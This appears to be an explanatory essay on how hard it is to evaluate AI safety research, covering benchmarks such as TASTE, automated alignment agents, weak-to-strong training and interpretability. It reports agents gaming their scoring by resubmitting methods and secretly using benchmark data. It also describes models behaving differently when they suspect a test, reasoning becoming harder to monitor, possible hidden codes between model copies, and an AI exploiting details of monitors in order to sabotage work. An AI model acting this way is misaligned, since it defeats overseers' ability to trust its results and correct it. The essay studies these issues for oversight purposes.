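### Late outcomes, irreversible actions and rare disasters

Scoring forecasts works well for hurricanes because the outcomes arrive within days and new storms keep coming. A system that makes predictions about 2050 won't get a score until 2050, by which time its developers will have replaced it many times. The value of safety research can also take years to become clear. An evaluator can also ask for short-term predictions, but success at those may not carry over to long-term ones, just as DeepMind's skill at predicting storm tracks did not carry over to wind speeds.

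Some predictions change the outcomes they are tested against, unlike hurricane forecasts, which don't affect the hurricane's path. Suppose an AI system predicts that a dam will fail, and engineers drain the reservoir. The dam stays up, and nobody finds out whether it would have failed with the reservoir full. A system that can act in the world may also be able to improve its score by making its own predictions come true. Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities only if the forecaster can't influence the outcome.

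Some actions cannot be undone. A laboratory can discard a protein that fails to bind, but nobody can recall a self-spreading organism after its release. If an AI system recommends releasing one, there may be no second trial, and the system's record on reversible decisions is little evidence of whether this recommendation is right.

Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to check even when the action can be repeated. Suppose a dam has a one in a thousand chance of failing each year. One forecaster gives that probability every year, while another says one in a million. The dam has a 90% chance of surviving the next century, and if it does, the second forecaster will have the better Brier score. Both scores will be almost perfect, because the Brier score gives little weight to small differences near zero. But a city that relied on the second forecaster would underestimate its risk by a factor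 of a thousand.

Gathering enough evidence about rare failures can cause disasters. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a system fails catastrophically less than once in a million uses, but its true rate is one in 100,000. If she runs three million trials in the real world, she should expect about 30 catastrophes. Simulated trials are safe, but her conclusion then depends on how closely the simulation resembles the world, which the simulated trials can't establish.

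She might try to run fewer trials by using two safeguards, so that harm occurs only if both fail. After 3,000 trials of each without a failure, she could put each failure rate below one in a thousand, and multiplying the two would give one in a million. But this is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and two AI systems might not, since different models often make the same mistakes. To confirm that figure without assuming independence, she would have to test both safeguards together, which would again take about three million trials.

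## Judging proposals for AI safety research

Evaluators can score a hurricane forecast within five days and test a protein design in a laboratory, but they have no comparable way to test a proposal for AI safety research. Results may take years, and evaluators see them only for proposals that someone carries out. Somebody still has to choose between proposals, and AI companies may soon want AI systems to do it so that safety research keeps up with AI development.

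### Matching the experts

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often AI models prefer the same proposals as experienced safety researchers. They built their benchmark in four steps:

1. They collected 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have led to each one. The team discarded the weak questions and added some of its own, which left 45.
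2. Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each question, or 135 in total.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and stated how confident they were.
4. The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after the discussion. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

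This produced 92 pairs from 50 proposals. One of the 135 proposals concerns safeguards around an AI system that might try to sabotage its users' work. Researchers often test such safeguards by giving a team a written description of how they work and having the team attack them. An AI system inside the safeguards could notice things that the description leaves out, such as a delay while a monitor checks its output. The proposal is to measure whether this extra information makes attacks more successful. An experienced researcher may have a firm opinion on whether that is worth several months of work but can't prove that the opinion is right.

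Baig and colleagues estimated human performance by comparing the correct answers with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the answer. The researchers' scores agreed with the correct answers 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other 18 models agreed between about 41% and 60% of the time. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

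### What 92 pairs can show

If a model agrees with a fraction p of n independent pairs, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/92) ≈ 0.051.

Fable 5's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, based on a 95% confidence interval of about two standard errors in each direction. Narrowing this to two points either way would take about 2,300 pairs. The human estimate, from 85 pairs, has an interval of roughly 68% to 86%. The 17-point gap between the two estimates is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. But many pairs share a proposal, which makes all these figures less certain than the formula implies.

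Fable 5's lead over chance is less secure, because it was the best of 19 models. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would have about a 4% chance of agreeing with the experts on at least 55 of the 92. Among 19 such judges, at least one would score that high about half the time. There is some evidence that luck doesn't fully explain Fable 5's score. The score rose from 48% to 60% as the model used more reasoning effort, and it agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

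If that 69% comes from the same runs as the 60%, Fable 5 agreed on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. The judges had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. When the team removed the question, the models' agreement on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

The lowest score, about 41%, is consistent with guessing, because a model with no relevant ability would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. A score reliably below 40% would mean that the model's verdicts contained information about the experts' preferences, and that reversing the verdicts would give better predictions.

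### Agreement and correctness

Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 77% when q is about 87% or about 13%, because two researchers who are each wrong 87% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 87% of the time.

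It is unlikely that these researchers are wrong seven times out of eight, but their judgments may not be independent, because all ten came from two organizations, a fellowship and a research center. If they had learned the same mistaken views about which techniques work, they could agree 77% of the time and still pick the better proposal no more than half the time.

Even if each researcher is right 87% of the time, a model that always picked the better proposal would score only 87%, because it would lose points whenever the expert was wrong. A model could also score well by learning the experts' habits. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' preferences, the models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

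The 92 pairs are also unusually easy for people to judge. Before the discussions, researchers who had scored the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgments made with strong confidence, which were only 65 of the 353 comparisons, and 42% for those made with medium confidence. So experts had no consensus for a model to match on most choices between proposals.

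The researchers may have needed more time. Before the discussions, they had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Other benchmarks of research judgment don't rely on expert opinion. *TastyBench* had models predict how quickly papers would collect citations, though its creators suspect that this is a flawed measure of a project's value. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used experimental results instead. A model received a fixed research problem and designed one experiment after another, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. On average across tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human expert on each task. It reached the same result with less than half the computing power, although the confidence interval ran from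 slightly less than the expert used to less than a quarter of that amount. The score doesn't measure whether the problem was worth solving, since the model didn't choose it.

### Ten failures that a program can measure

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also started from fixed problems, in this case ten kinds of bad behavior that existing benchmarks could measure in small language models. For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce it. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate program. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

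The score used three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean. If a method closed 90%, 40% and 60% of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score was the cube root of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6, which is 60%. If it closed none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score was zero, however well it did on the others.

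| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it treats as false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets demographic groups shape its output | 60% |
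| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues expected the agents to look for shortcuts, so they kept the test questions hidden and rejected methods that made the model worse at general tasks. They also tested the results on another benchmark that the agents never saw, where the top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model. An AI monitor read each method's code before it ran. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded them. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others had secretly used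 benchmark data. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it might have missed tricks that another model would notice.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But the researchers had up to eight hours to write down one idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could learn from about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, a problem that a second attempt might have fixed. Luck also tends to inflate the best of 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, AI agents search for methods, and people refine the results.

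With the benchmarks, an evaluator can test an agent's idea by training a model with it and measuring the results, instead of judging the idea herself. This works even if the agent is dishonest or nobody understands why the method works. She still has to decide whether the benchmarks measure what she cares about. MASK, a benchmark for deception, uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then tests whether the model says something else under pressure. A model that gave the same false answer both times would pass. The study also can't show that these ten failures are the most important ones, or that a method that works on models of up to 14 billion parameters will work on a far more capable one. In an early trial on a larger scale, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 using about 2,400 examples. The resulting model came close to the released model's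 scores, but only on the same ten failures.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

For questions without such measurements, developers could train a strong model on the judgments of weaker evaluators and hope that it learns to judge better than they do. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in the role of the human evaluator:

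1. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on questions with known answers.
2. The supervisor answered new questions, making some mistakes, and they trained a larger model, the student, on those answers.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the true answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

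recovered gap = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 79%, and the copy trained on true answers 85%. The student has recovered 9 points of the 15-point gap between the supervisor and the copy, or 60%. A student that repeated all the supervisor's mistakes would score 70% and recover none of the gap.

A student model can do better than its supervisor because it already knows a lot from its earlier training, and the supervisor's answers mainly indicate which task to do. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on the answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks between that model and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. It recovered nearly 80% when they also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where the supervisor disagreed. But students usually recovered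 only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. That task is the most similar of those tested to choosing between research proposals.

A result that Moses Charikar and colleagues proved in 2024 helps explain when the method works. Suppose a supervisor scores two rewordings of the same proposal at 60 and 84, and its true value is 70. A student that always gives equivalent proposals equal scores will learn the average, 72. The supervisor's mean squared error is (10² + 14²)/2 = 148 and the student's is 2² = 4, so the student improves by 144, which is also the mean squared difference between their scores (12²). Under the theorem's conditions, the improvement is at least as large as this difference. One condition is that the student is capable of learning the true scores. But if the supervisor overrates a fashionable topic and scores both versions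 at 80, the student will learn 80 and be no more accurate than the supervisor.

An evaluator of safety research has to worry mostly about systematic errors of this kind. A strong model trained on her judgments could learn either which proposals are good or which ones she would approve. These differ only where she is wrong, and nobody can check those cases. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be especially easy for future models to imitate. They also noted that their student models' training data probably included examples of people performing similar tasks, which won't be true for tasks that no human can do.

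Nobody can measure the recovered gap on questions beyond every expert, because calculating the ceiling requires true answers. In April 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that searched for better weak-to-strong methods. A program could score their attempts because the test questions had known answers. Success on those questions is encouraging, but applying the method to questions beyond every expert is an extrapolation.

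### Reading the model's internal activity

An evaluator who can't judge a proposal might look inside the model for signs that it is misleading her. This is like trusting the halting box because of a theory of how it works, but nobody has a complete theory of how large language models work. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully explain the mechanisms inside models. That has proved difficult, and in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a shift toward safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team reported a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

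One newer approach turns a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent information while it works, into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model. The first describes an activation in English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

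An accurate reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activation, but not that the description is true when read as ordinary English. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which, for example, "harbor" stands for an intention to deceive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their case studies with other methods. The descriptions became more informative during training and helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Finding such cases is valuable because a system's track record is misleading if it behaves differently during tests.

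Such tools are becoming more important because models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already uses monitors based on text descriptions of internal activity, but its team says they aren't reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

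Even a perfect tool would mainly provide evidence of honesty. Suppose the evaluator could confirm that a model sincerely believes the proposal about safeguards is the best available. She would know that it wasn't trying to mislead her, but not that its answer was right, because the model could still be mistaken, as honest researchers often are.

### Breaking a judgment into parts

Optimists hope to divide a hard judgment into smaller ones that people or machines can check. The discussions among the TASTE researchers give this some support. According to Baig and colleagues, 17% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, 6% because both researchers found the text confusing, 5% because it was unclear how far the proposals answered the question, and 9% because a researcher didn't know about earlier work. Together these account for 37% of disagreements, and a careful assistant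 could clear up many of them. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new cases, and a small experiment might settle some of those.

For the proposal about safeguards, an AI assistant could search for earlier studies and run a pilot to test whether the attacks work at all. The evaluator could read those studies and rerun the pilot, so she wouldn't have to trust the assistant's opinion of the proposal.

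Dividing up the work has helped with at least one task that people find slow to evaluate. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarize books by summarizing short sections, then summarizing the summaries, and so on. People could judge each step without reading the book. The final summaries were mostly accurate enough to be useful, but some read like a list of events. A person who checked every section could still miss a theme that emerged only across the whole book.

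In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes an AI assistant that would turn vague questions about a model into criteria that experiments can test, and then produce the evidence. One of his examples is whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer or only justifies an answer reached before the reasoning was written. To test this, an experimenter could change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. He wants to train the assistant on many oversight tasks with verified results, so that people have grounds to trust it on new ones.

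The evaluator then has to decide whether the criterion measures what the question is about. A model might change its answer because it noticed the edit, even if its original reasoning had no effect on the original answer. Training on verified tasks raises the same doubt as weak-to-strong training, since skill at those tasks may not carry over to questions nobody can verify.

Errors in the parts can add up as well, as in a debate about a conclusion that needs every subclaim to be true. If each of 20 judgments is independently right 95% of the time, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. The evaluator also has to notice if the list of parts leaves something out. The proposal about safeguards could pass every check even though publishing the results would help attackers, if nobody had thought to check for that.

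The TASTE discussions also offer some evidence against the optimists. Talking in pairs should have cleared up many misreadings, yet overall agreement between the two pairs was 49% afterward, compared with 53% before. Some of the remaining disagreement was about how to combine the parts. In 21% of disagreements, researchers differed over how important, feasible or original a proposal was, or over how much weight each quality deserved. Two researchers may agree that the project on safeguards is almost certain to produce a modest result and that a rival project has a one in ten chance of a major one, yet still choose differently. Checking the parts again won't settle who is right.
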